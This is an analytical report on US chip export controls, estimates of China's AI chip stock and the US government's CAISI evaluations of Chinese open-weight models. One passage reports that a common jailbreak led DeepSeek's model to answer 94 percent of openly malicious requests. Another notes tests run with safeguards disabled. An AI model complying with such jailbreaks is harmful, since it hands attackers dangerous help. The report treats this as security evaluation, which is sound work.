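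Supporters of the controls replied that the rules had barely begun to work. The first version, in October 2022, restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and connection speed. Officials expected it to leave Chinese customers with the V100, a 2017 chip, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a compliant replacement. According to CSIS, they did not know that Nvidia could reduce a finished A100's connection speed by blowing tiny fuses on the chip. Nvidia sold the result as the A800 and made the H800 with only minor redesign.

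Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but the government did not ban the two chips until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in roughly that period, including some chips unsuited to AI. DeepSeek could have bought its H800s legally. The first controls therefore failed in the case of V3, because officials misjudged what a chip company could do and then took ten months to fix a known mistake.

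Heim and Huang concluded that the later rules "haven't yet had time to bite". Chinese companies were still using data centres they had built before the restrictions, and would feel the shortage when they needed to expand. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said much the same: "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." RAND noted that DeepSeek had relied on Nvidia because Chinese chips were scarcer and worse.

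Supporters could argue indefinitely that the policy needs more time, but Heim and Huang made a testable prediction. They expected the controls to have a significant effect on the best Chinese models if the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips to train.

### How the argument looks in late 2026

In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim predicted in 2025 that China would probably match American models that year, while the United States would keep its lead in total computing power. The prediction about computing power has held up better. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, estimates that the best Chinese models are six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests, and that the United States has roughly 16 times China's computing power.

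In January 2025 Amodei had judged V3 close to American models that were seven to ten months older. The two lags come from different methods, so they don't prove that China has gained ground, but they don't suggest that it has fallen further behind either. The controls seem to have limited China's supply of chips without clearly widening the gap between models. Nobody can observe how small the gap would be if Chinese companies could have bought any chips they wanted.

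80,000 Hours cites an estimate that computing power alone would put China about 13 months behind, and attributes much of the difference to distillation, which Chinese developers dispute. Chinese companies also rent American chips in foreign data centres. This loophole, which Brookings mentioned in January 2025, has weakened the controls more than the benefits of scarcity have. DeepSeek is trying to depend less on Nvidia. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the company planned a data centre with 160,000 Huawei chips.

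Investors' main fear in January 2025, that cheaper models would reduce demand for chips, was wrong. On the day share prices fell, analysts at the investment bank Cantor told clients that the industry would want more computing power and recommended buying Nvidia shares. By late 2026 Amazon said it could not meet its customers' demand for computing that year or the next. Markets remained almost as easy to surprise. In July, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, had rocked them again.

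## Counting China's AI chips

Outsiders still disagree about how many chips even one company, DeepSeek, owns. An estimate for all of China has to cover chips that Chinese companies design, foreign chips they buy legally, smuggled chips and chips they rent in other countries. Nobody publishes the total, so analysts estimate it from company accounts, customs records, indictments and news reports.

### A common unit

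AI chips differ so much in speed that a simple count means little. Analysts convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), which compare each chip with Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip that first shipped in 2022. They usually divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion. For example, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. Each does about 15 percent as much arithmetic as an H100, so together they count as 224,000 H100e.

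The unit suits training, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. It works less well for running a finished model, because the chip then spends much of its time reading the model from memory. The H20 has fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for this work. The same 1.5 million chips could therefore be equivalent to 224,000 H100s or more than 1.5 million, depending on whether their owners use them to train models or run them.

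A compute figure is also ambiguous if it doesn't specify the numerical precision of the operations. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. An H100 performs 16-bit operations half as fast as 8-bit ones, so the total would be about 800,000 H100e if the speaker meant 8-bit operations and 1.6 million if the speaker meant 16-bit ones.

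### Adding up the sources

ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimated each source of chips separately in early 2026.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

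Legal imports are the easiest to estimate because Nvidia and its American competitor AMD publish their accounts. Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of the total but contribute about three-quarters of the uncertainty.

The range for the total runs almost exactly from the sum of the four low estimates to the sum of the four high ones. That is probably too wide if the errors are unrelated, since all four estimates are unlikely to be far too low at once. A rough calculation that treats the errors as independent gives 2.2 to 4 million. The wider range makes more sense if a single mistake could affect several of the estimates.

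Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models. He also arrived at about 2.8 million, and the two did not compare figures until they had finished. The agreement is encouraging, but Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk that his method involved more guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts.

New sources of supply can also make a good count out of date. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for games and design, to run AI. Legal imports could grow too. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes how the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic and has better memory. The opinion article *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*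 (2026) reports that American regulators had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips by November 2026. If all of these were H200s and reached their buyers, they would nearly triple the legal total in the table. But Beijing had told its AI companies to hold off buying them, so the number approved is a poor estimate of the number delivered.

### Huawei's output

Huawei designs about three-quarters of the Chinese chips in Zakaria's estimate, measured by computing power, and does not publish how many it makes. One way to estimate its output is to start with silicon wafers. A factory prints many processors, or dies, on each wafer, and defects ruin some of them. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies is

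Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of a die. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70 percent. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of dies measuring 800 square millimetres would work. Huawei cut its dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres for its 2026 chips, which by this formula would raise the yield from 18 to 35 percent. Outsiders do not know the factory's real defect rate, so even a perfect count of wafers would leave a wide range of possible chips.

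Memory gives a tighter limit. An advanced AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China has only begun to make in quantity. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, of 16 gigabytes each, before American controls on memory took effect. Epoch AI estimated how many chips Huawei could still make from that stockpile in 2026:

- Huawei's share of the stockpile, assumed to be 80 percent: 166 million gigabytes
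- memory used in earlier chips, allowing for a 20 percent loss in packaging: 122 million gigabytes
- memory left: about 45 million gigabytes
- output, at 128 gigabytes a chip and with the same packaging loss: 280,000 chips

The result is very sensitive to Huawei's assumed share of the stockpile because it depends on the difference between two much larger numbers. Huawei could make about 150,000 more chips if it got 70 percent of the stockpile and about 410,000 more if it got 90 percent.

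Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, including those made with smuggled memory, Chinese high-bandwidth memory or a slower substitute. Their combined computing power would equal that of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100 equivalents Epoch expects from Nvidia.

Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differed by a factor of four. On 12 June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Private estimates were much higher. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) collects several of them. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 of the newest model alone, the 910C. The research firm Bernstein expected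 700,000 Ascends in all, and SemiAnalysis expected 805,000. In a separate article, SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei would be able to make millions.

Later evidence favoured a figure near 800,000, which Epoch AI adopted. Engineers who took a 910C apart found processor dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and memory from South Korea. Huawei had obtained TSMC wafers through another company. A summary of a talk by SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel, published by AI Engineer, gives the total as 2.9 million dies. Each 910C uses two, so that would be enough for 1.45 million chips without any Chinese-made dies.

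You and colleagues suggest that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. That would explain much of the difference, since Epoch AI thinks Chinese HBM can support only about 240,000 Ascend chips even in 2026. *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* quotes Kessler as referring to Huawei's "production capacity". Members of Congress could easily have taken this as the number of chips China would have, much as the public mistook estimates of how many missiles Moscow could build for forecasts of how many it would build.

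The setting may have encouraged Kessler to give a low figure. He was testifying about the budget of the bureau that enforces the controls (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget*, 2025). But he also warned Congress against a "false sense of security" and said China was catching up quickly.

The higher figure is still an estimate, and Epoch AI relied heavily on SemiAnalysis for it. Epoch AI has also had to correct its figure for Ascends in 2024, from a reported 200,000 in an earlier article to about 450,000 in its later dataset.

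Even an accurate count can overstate how useful the chips are. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

### Smuggled chips

Analysts can estimate chip smuggling from the chips that disappear on their way to legitimate buyers or from the chips on sale in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses both methods.

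For the first method, Epoch AI added up the chips in cases from indictments and news investigations, and got about 282,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Two cases account for almost 90 percent of this, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Some of the chips may never have reached China, and investigators have certainly missed other shipments.

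The estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling investigators missed, as a simplified calculation shows. If half of the reported chips, or 141,000 H100e, reached China and investigators had found 80 percent of all smuggling, the true total would be about 176,000. At a detection rate of 25 percent it would be 564,000, and at 10 percent 1.4 million. Epoch AI's full simulation gives similar results, with a median of 530,000 and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI chose 25 percent as the most likely detection rate partly because investigators catch roughly that share of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud, though nobody knows whether chip smuggling is similar.

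The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high figures gives 1.8 million. Both extremes are very unlikely, but this method cannot produce a narrow range. Combining both methods, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

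This estimate and ChinaTalk's 452,000 both build on a CNAS estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, so one is not an independent check on the other. ChinaTalk counted each of those chips as one H100e, although CNAS's model included many older A100s. By Epoch AI's conversion, they come to only 103,000 H100e. News can also change such estimates substantially. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

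Customs data offer more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e. Some of the gap could have an innocent cause, such as goods passing through a third country. But after Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. Either the permits stopped much of the trade or smugglers found another route.

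Public records directly show only small numbers of chips. C4ADS (2026), a report from a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips over about half a year.

The Megaspeed case shows that even a large, well-documented shipment can be hard to trace. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows that none of the remaining roughly 50,000 may have reached China. In 2026 the Justice Department was criminally investigating where Megaspeed's chips had gone.

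That November, the case became a political scandal over the personal ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the head of Megaspeed, who was alleged to be a Chinese spy. Nvidia's board dismissed Huang and reinstated him 11 days later. Huang told Congress that he had not believed she was a spy and did not think he had given her sensitive information. The scandal did not reveal where the missing chips were.

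### Rented chips

Renting American chips in foreign data centres has generally been legal, so there are few indictments to count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper limit is so high because American cloud companies own about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold since 2022 and do not disclose how much of that computing power Chinese customers use. None of the four largest would give ChinaTalk a figure when it asked.

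Chips that Chinese developers rent abroad belong in an estimate of what China can train. ChinaTalk doubts that developers can use them for large training runs, because data takes too long to travel between countries, but developers can avoid that problem by moving the data once. Fortune (2025) describes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of training data, intending to build models there and bring them home.

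In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a remote-access rule that requires exporters to get a licence before shipping top chips to foreign data centres that serve large Chinese customers. The rule depends on what exporters know about a data centre's customers, and it does not cover the renting of chips already abroad. A bill that would let the department require licences for chip rental passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 but had not become law by December.

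Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites early reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu had delayed releases and that Asian data centres had spare capacity. It suggests that China's capability lag could grow to nine months. American companies were also making their models harder to copy at the time, so a longer lag might not be due to the rule. Still, a government can cut off rented chips much faster than it can reduce a stock of purchased ones, so last year's total is a weak guide to next year's.

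### From chips to capability

An observatory that knew exactly how many chips each country had would still need to know how much models improve for a given amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 600 units of compute to train today would take 100 a year from now.

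This gives a simple way to turn a compute gap into a lag. If the leader has R times as much compute, efficiency improves E-fold a year and the follower's compute grows G-fold a year, then

lag in years = ln R ÷ ln(E × G)

Chip Briefing's *Weekly* cites Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies' holdings, excluding smuggled and offshore chips, grew from the equivalent of 244,000 H100 chips in early 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025. That is growth of about 2.2-fold a year. The ratio of American to Chinese AI compute is less certain. 80,000 Hours puts it at 16, but Epoch AI's customs data suggest seven, since 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The figures may differ because American companies also own many chips in other countries.

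| American advantage in compute | Efficiency gain of 3× a year | 6× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 12 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| 16 times | 18 months | 13 months | 11 months |

With an advantage of 16 and a sixfold gain, the formula gives the 13-month lag that 80,000 Hours cites. Every entry is longer than the six and a half months that tests show. The calculation assumes that both countries discover the same methods at the same time and devote the same share of their chips to training. In practice, Chinese developers can learn from published American work and from the outputs of American models. Epoch AI also finds that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers.

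The American figures used for comparison were wrong too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. About 33,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in three months, and that many chips is little more than 1 percent of ChinaTalk's total for China. An analyst who overestimated Claude's training compute could wrongly conclude that China lacked the chips to match it, much as analysts in the 1940s relied too heavily on the American bomb project as a timetable.

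Kaplan also published evidence of where the improvement came from. Developers first train a model to predict text, and its remaining error is called the pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, says three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but rose from 130 to 140 on an index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same loss as each other but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored only 137. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems.

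According to Epoch AI, pretraining made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when European officials drafted the AI Act, and was a reasonable guide to capability. An estimate based on a model's size and the amount of text used in pretraining now misses much of what makes the model capable.

Anthropic gains from looking efficient, but the disclosure could also bring it more regulation. According to IT之家, co-founder Sam McCandlish said publicly that the company wanted the training threshold for regulating large developers' models lowered to 10²⁵ operations, and that this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

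### What chip counts predict well

Chip counts are a better guide to how widely a country can run its models. A rival can copy a training method, but every answer a model gives takes time on a chip. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than all the legally imported and Chinese-designed chips that Chinese companies held. OpenAI used roughly half of that computing power to serve about a billion people, or one H100e for every 1,200 users. At that rate, ByteDance's chatbot would need about 320,000 H100e for its 380 million monthly users. The real figure could be much lower if its users make fewer requests or ByteDance gives them a smaller model. Even so, a popular product competes with research for scarce chips.

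The number of chips also affects what a finished model can do. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) could solve harder problems when testers let them use more compute. A country with few chips might therefore match a rival's model in a short test but be unable to run as many copies for as long, which matters for cyberattacks and automated research.

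H100-equivalents are a crude unit because they ignore memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. The unit also changes the comparison with China. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its 2026 output would be about 0.5 percent of Nvidia's measured by arithmetic, but 1.4 percent measured by memory speed.

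Individual data centres are easier to assess than a whole country because analysts can compare chip estimates with a site's buildings and power supply. Epoch AI puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Adding up known sites would still undercount China's chips. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because the data cover only systems that researchers have verified.

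## The US government's tests of Chinese models, 2025–2026

A chip count gives only a rough idea of what a country's models can do, but an observatory can learn more about open-weight models by testing them. CAISI published four reports on Chinese open-weight models between September 2025 and July 2026. In May 2026 it judged that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. Stanford University's AI Index, using data from March, reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent. Both figures can be correct because they come from different tests and are calculated in very different ways.

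### What the four reports found

| Published | Chinese models | Main result on capability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks |
| 12 December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | Best Chinese model so far, but only a modest improvement on V3.1 |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the American frontier |
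| 17 July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Similar to an American model from December 2025 overall, and to one from February 2026 in cyber tasks |

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks for the September report, which President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for. It also tested the models' security. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

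The scores were more mixed than Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, suggested when he announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". In a table CAISI published in December, DeepSeek's V3.1 scored 89.0 percent on MMLU-Pro, an exam in many subjects, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.8. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, V3.1 scored 40.0 and GPT-5 scored 73.5. Kimi K2 Thinking was also uneven. It beat GPT-5 on a set of competition mathematics problems, 93.1 to 91.8, but on Cybench it did no better than V3.1 and worse than gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

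The first report appeared more than eight months after R1 had shaken the stock market. CAISI then became faster, publishing its results on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model came out and those on GLM-5.2 after 31 days. Even after a month, a report can be out of date when it appears. CAISI's July report called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release, but Moonshot had announced a much larger one, Kimi K3, the day before the report was published.

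### How CAISI runs a test

American companies keep the parameters of their best models private, so CAISI sends its questions to those models over the internet. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the center instead downloads the parameters of open-weight models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and runs them on cloud servers it controls. The Chinese developer therefore never sees the questions and can't give the testers a different model from the one it released.

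CAISI uses the developer's recommended settings and then tries to reproduce one of the developer's published scores. For V4 Pro it used GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. CAISI would have suspected a mistake in its own installation if its score had been much lower than DeepSeek's, but the two scores matched.

Comparing a model's GPQA score with its published score is a sensible check, but it covers only part of the testing. A model answers GPQA questions without tools. V4 Pro did worst on agent tasks, which require tools, and on a test of abstract puzzles. A model could match its published GPQA score and still do badly as an agent because the testers' tools didn't suit it.

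CAISI gives every model the same simple agent program, part of a testing package called Inspect, and a fixed budget. It measures the budget in weighted tokens, which count each token of output in full, each token of new input at 23 percent, and every token of input, including repeats, at 2 percent. An agent that writes 50,000 tokens, reads 100,000 tokens of new material and takes in 2 million tokens altogether, because it rereads its notes at each step, uses

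50,000 + 23,000 + 40,000 = 113,000 weighted tokens.

The limit is 1 million for the hardest tasks and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Fixed limits stop a developer from getting a better score by using more computing. They also mean CAISI measures what a model can do within those limits, which may be well short of its best.

Scores also depend on other choices about elicitation. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics until CAISI used a three-line prompt that Z.ai had written for the purpose. A tester who didn't know about the prompt would have reported a weaker model. CAISI also tested versions of GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not lower their scores. This makes the comparison of ability fairer, but a criminal can download GLM-5.2 and cannot get that version of Opus 4.8, so the American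 lead in what an ordinary attacker can use is smaller than the scores suggest.

### Turning thousands of answers into one score

A model has a separate score on each benchmark, but officials usually want one figure. A simple average would treat a point gained on an easy test like a point gained on a hard one. It would also be useless for comparing models that took different tests. Such comparisons are common because testers retire benchmarks once most models do well on them.

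CAISI (2026) uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for school examinations. It estimates the ability of every test-taker and the difficulty of every question together. The version CAISI chose is the simplest:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and p is the chance that the model solves the task. When θ equals δ, p is 50 percent. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results, which for the V4 Pro report covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. A model gets a high ability if it solves tasks that only strong models solve, since those tasks are assigned a high difficulty.

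CAISI then stretches the ability scale so that 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so:

- the difference is 460 points
- GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400) ≈ 14 times V4 Pro's
- on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1
- GPT-5.5 therefore solves that task 14/15 of the time, or about 93 percent

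Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the 93 percent could be between about 92 and 95 percent.

The same 460 points make much less difference on very easy tasks. If V4 Pro solves a task 90 percent of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a 99 percent chance. If V4 Pro solves it 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5's chance is 61 percent.

These figures apply to single tasks, not to a whole benchmark, which mixes easy and hard ones. Suppose V4 Pro solves a test's three tasks 1, 50 and 99 percent of the time, for an average of 50 percent. GPT-5.5 would solve them about 12, 93 and nearly 100 percent of the time, for an average of 69 percent. A reader who saw only the averages would probably not guess that GPT-5.5's odds were 14 times better on every task.

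The formula makes the strong assumption that one number can describe a model's ability at everything. It also treats every answer as right or wrong, whereas PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built, gives partial credit. CAISI's reports do not explain how it reconciles the two. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard tools were designed for human examinations, with many people and few questions. AI testers usually have few models and many questions, and the models' abilities may fall into clusters. CAISI says it chose the simple formula partly because the formula predicts results well.

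### From 800 points to eight months

To estimate how far a Chinese model lags, CAISI plots models' ability against their release dates and looks for when American models reached the same level. V4 Pro scored 800 points when CAISI tested it in April 2026, similar to GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier, in August 2025. CAISI also draws a straight line through each country's record-setting models, and the American line runs roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

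The sampling error in this figure is small. American models rose by about 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or nearly 60 points a month, so an error of 28 points equals only about two weeks of progress. The choice of tests affects the figure far more. CAISI reports these scores, in percent, for V4 Pro and two American models. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, about two months before the test.

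| Benchmark | Questions public? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | Yes | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly withheld | 46 | 63 | 79 |
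| PortBench (translating programs) | No | 44 | 60 | 78 |

The first three tests alone would put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and about two months behind. DeepSeek reached roughly the same conclusion from benchmarks it selected itself. The last three tests show a much longer lag. Both sets of scores are accurate. The eight-month lag is an average across subjects, and the model is nearly up to date in mathematics but well behind in hacking.

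The estimated lag also depends on CAISI's decision to weight five subjects equally. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test CAISI gave V4 Pro, so it probably counted for about a fifth of the total, as much as three mathematics tests combined. Someone who considered mathematics a better guide to military or economic value could give it more weight and get a shorter lag from the same answers.

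### Contamination and held-out tests

PortBench tests whether a model can rewrite a working program in another programming language. CAISI built it and keeps the tasks private, so no developer can have trained on them. DeepSeek's weak result there might mean that contamination had inflated its scores on public tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists contamination and faulty questions among the problems with AI benchmarks. In one review, 42 percent of the questions in a popular school mathematics benchmark were invalid.

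But developers can raise a public benchmark score without copying its questions. According to *GLM-5.3*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, many laboratories routinely buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. A model trained on such data does get better at the kind of task in the benchmark, but improves less at tasks that no benchmark covers yet. American companies do this too, but if Chinese companies do it more, a held-out test will show a wider gap between them than public benchmarks do, even if nobody has cheated.

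Some evidence also suggests that contamination isn't the whole explanation. V4 Pro did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond even though that test draws on a public website of hacking exercises. PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond both require long chains of actions, so V4 Pro may be a weaker agent. Testers could separate the two explanations with a held-out set of short science questions. If V4 Pro scored 90 percent on those as well, its GPQA result would be sound and its weakness would be in long tasks.

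Like DeepSeek, Z.ai claimed more for its model than the test results supported. It placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but the model scored 42 percent on PortBench, well below Opus 4.6's 60 percent. CAISI nevertheless agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding.

### Why GLM-5.2 had two different lags

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, but similar in cyber tasks to Opus 4.6, then four months old. CAISI fitted a separate item response model to the cyber results, in effect conceding that one ability score doesn't fully describe a model.

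UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 with tests it designed itself and found much the same as CAISI, which is good evidence for CAISI's cyber result. The model performed like Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer exercises in which a model has to work its way through a simulated network. AISI therefore put it four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

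The scores in CAISI's last two reports do not really support the conclusion that China cut the overall lag from eight months to six between April and June. GLM-5.2 scored within about two percentage points of V4 Pro on all seven mathematics, science and software tests given to both models, and slightly worse on PortBench. Only its hacking score was clearly higher.

CAISI had changed the tests. The July results no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had been far behind, and added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 earned 21 percent of the available points and Opus 4.8 earned 38 percent. CAISI had no ExploitBench score for V4 Pro. Some of the two-month improvement may therefore come from the change in tests. To measure a change over time, CAISI would have to run both models on the same tests and publish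 both lags.

### Objections to the V4 Pro report

The May report drew criticism at once. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* said that CAISI probably had a political agenda, and Lutnick's announcement the previous September had indeed sounded triumphant. CAISI's best defence is that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also published findings that were awkward for a message of American victory, including that V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking attempts better than other Chinese models had.

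However, outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, so they have to trust CAISI about the test that counted most against V4 Pro. If CAISI published the tasks, outsiders could check the results, but developers could also train on the tasks, which would ruin the test. CAISI has instead described PortBench in general terms. It could also let another government's testers run it in private, which would show whether the scores depend on how CAISI set up the agent.

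Held-out tests are also less secret from some developers than from others. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own servers but had to send the same questions to American companies to test their models. Only the American companies could have kept the questions and trained on them, though there is no evidence that any did.

CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score of 32 percent on CTF-Archive-Diamond by testing it on a sample of the 285 challenges and using the item response model to predict its results on the rest. This is a normal use of the method, since a sample is enough to estimate a new model's ability if other models' results show how hard each challenge is. The estimate is still less certain than a score from a full run, and CAISI gave no margin of error for it, although cyber made up a fifth of the overall score.

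The cost comparison is weaker. In September 2025, CAISI found that one American model did similar work for 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best model. By May 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. CAISI had excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public tests or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This rule is reasonable for a customer who wants a model of about V4 Pro's quality, but it removes every expensive American model, so the result cannot show how much a customer would save by switching from GPT-5.5.

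The cheaper model also depends on the work. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input for V4 Pro, and OpenAI charged $0.75 for GPT-5.4 mini. For input the model had already processed, DeepSeek charged about $0.015 and OpenAI $0.075. V4 Pro will usually cost less for an agent that rereads a long file fifty times, and GPT-5.4 mini will cost less for a program that reads many new documents once and writes short answers.

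The Decoder objected mainly that another index showed a different trend. CAISI's chart appeared to show American models increasing their lead, whereas a chart from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, showed a fairly constant gap. The two use different tests. scaling01 (2026) calculates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability.

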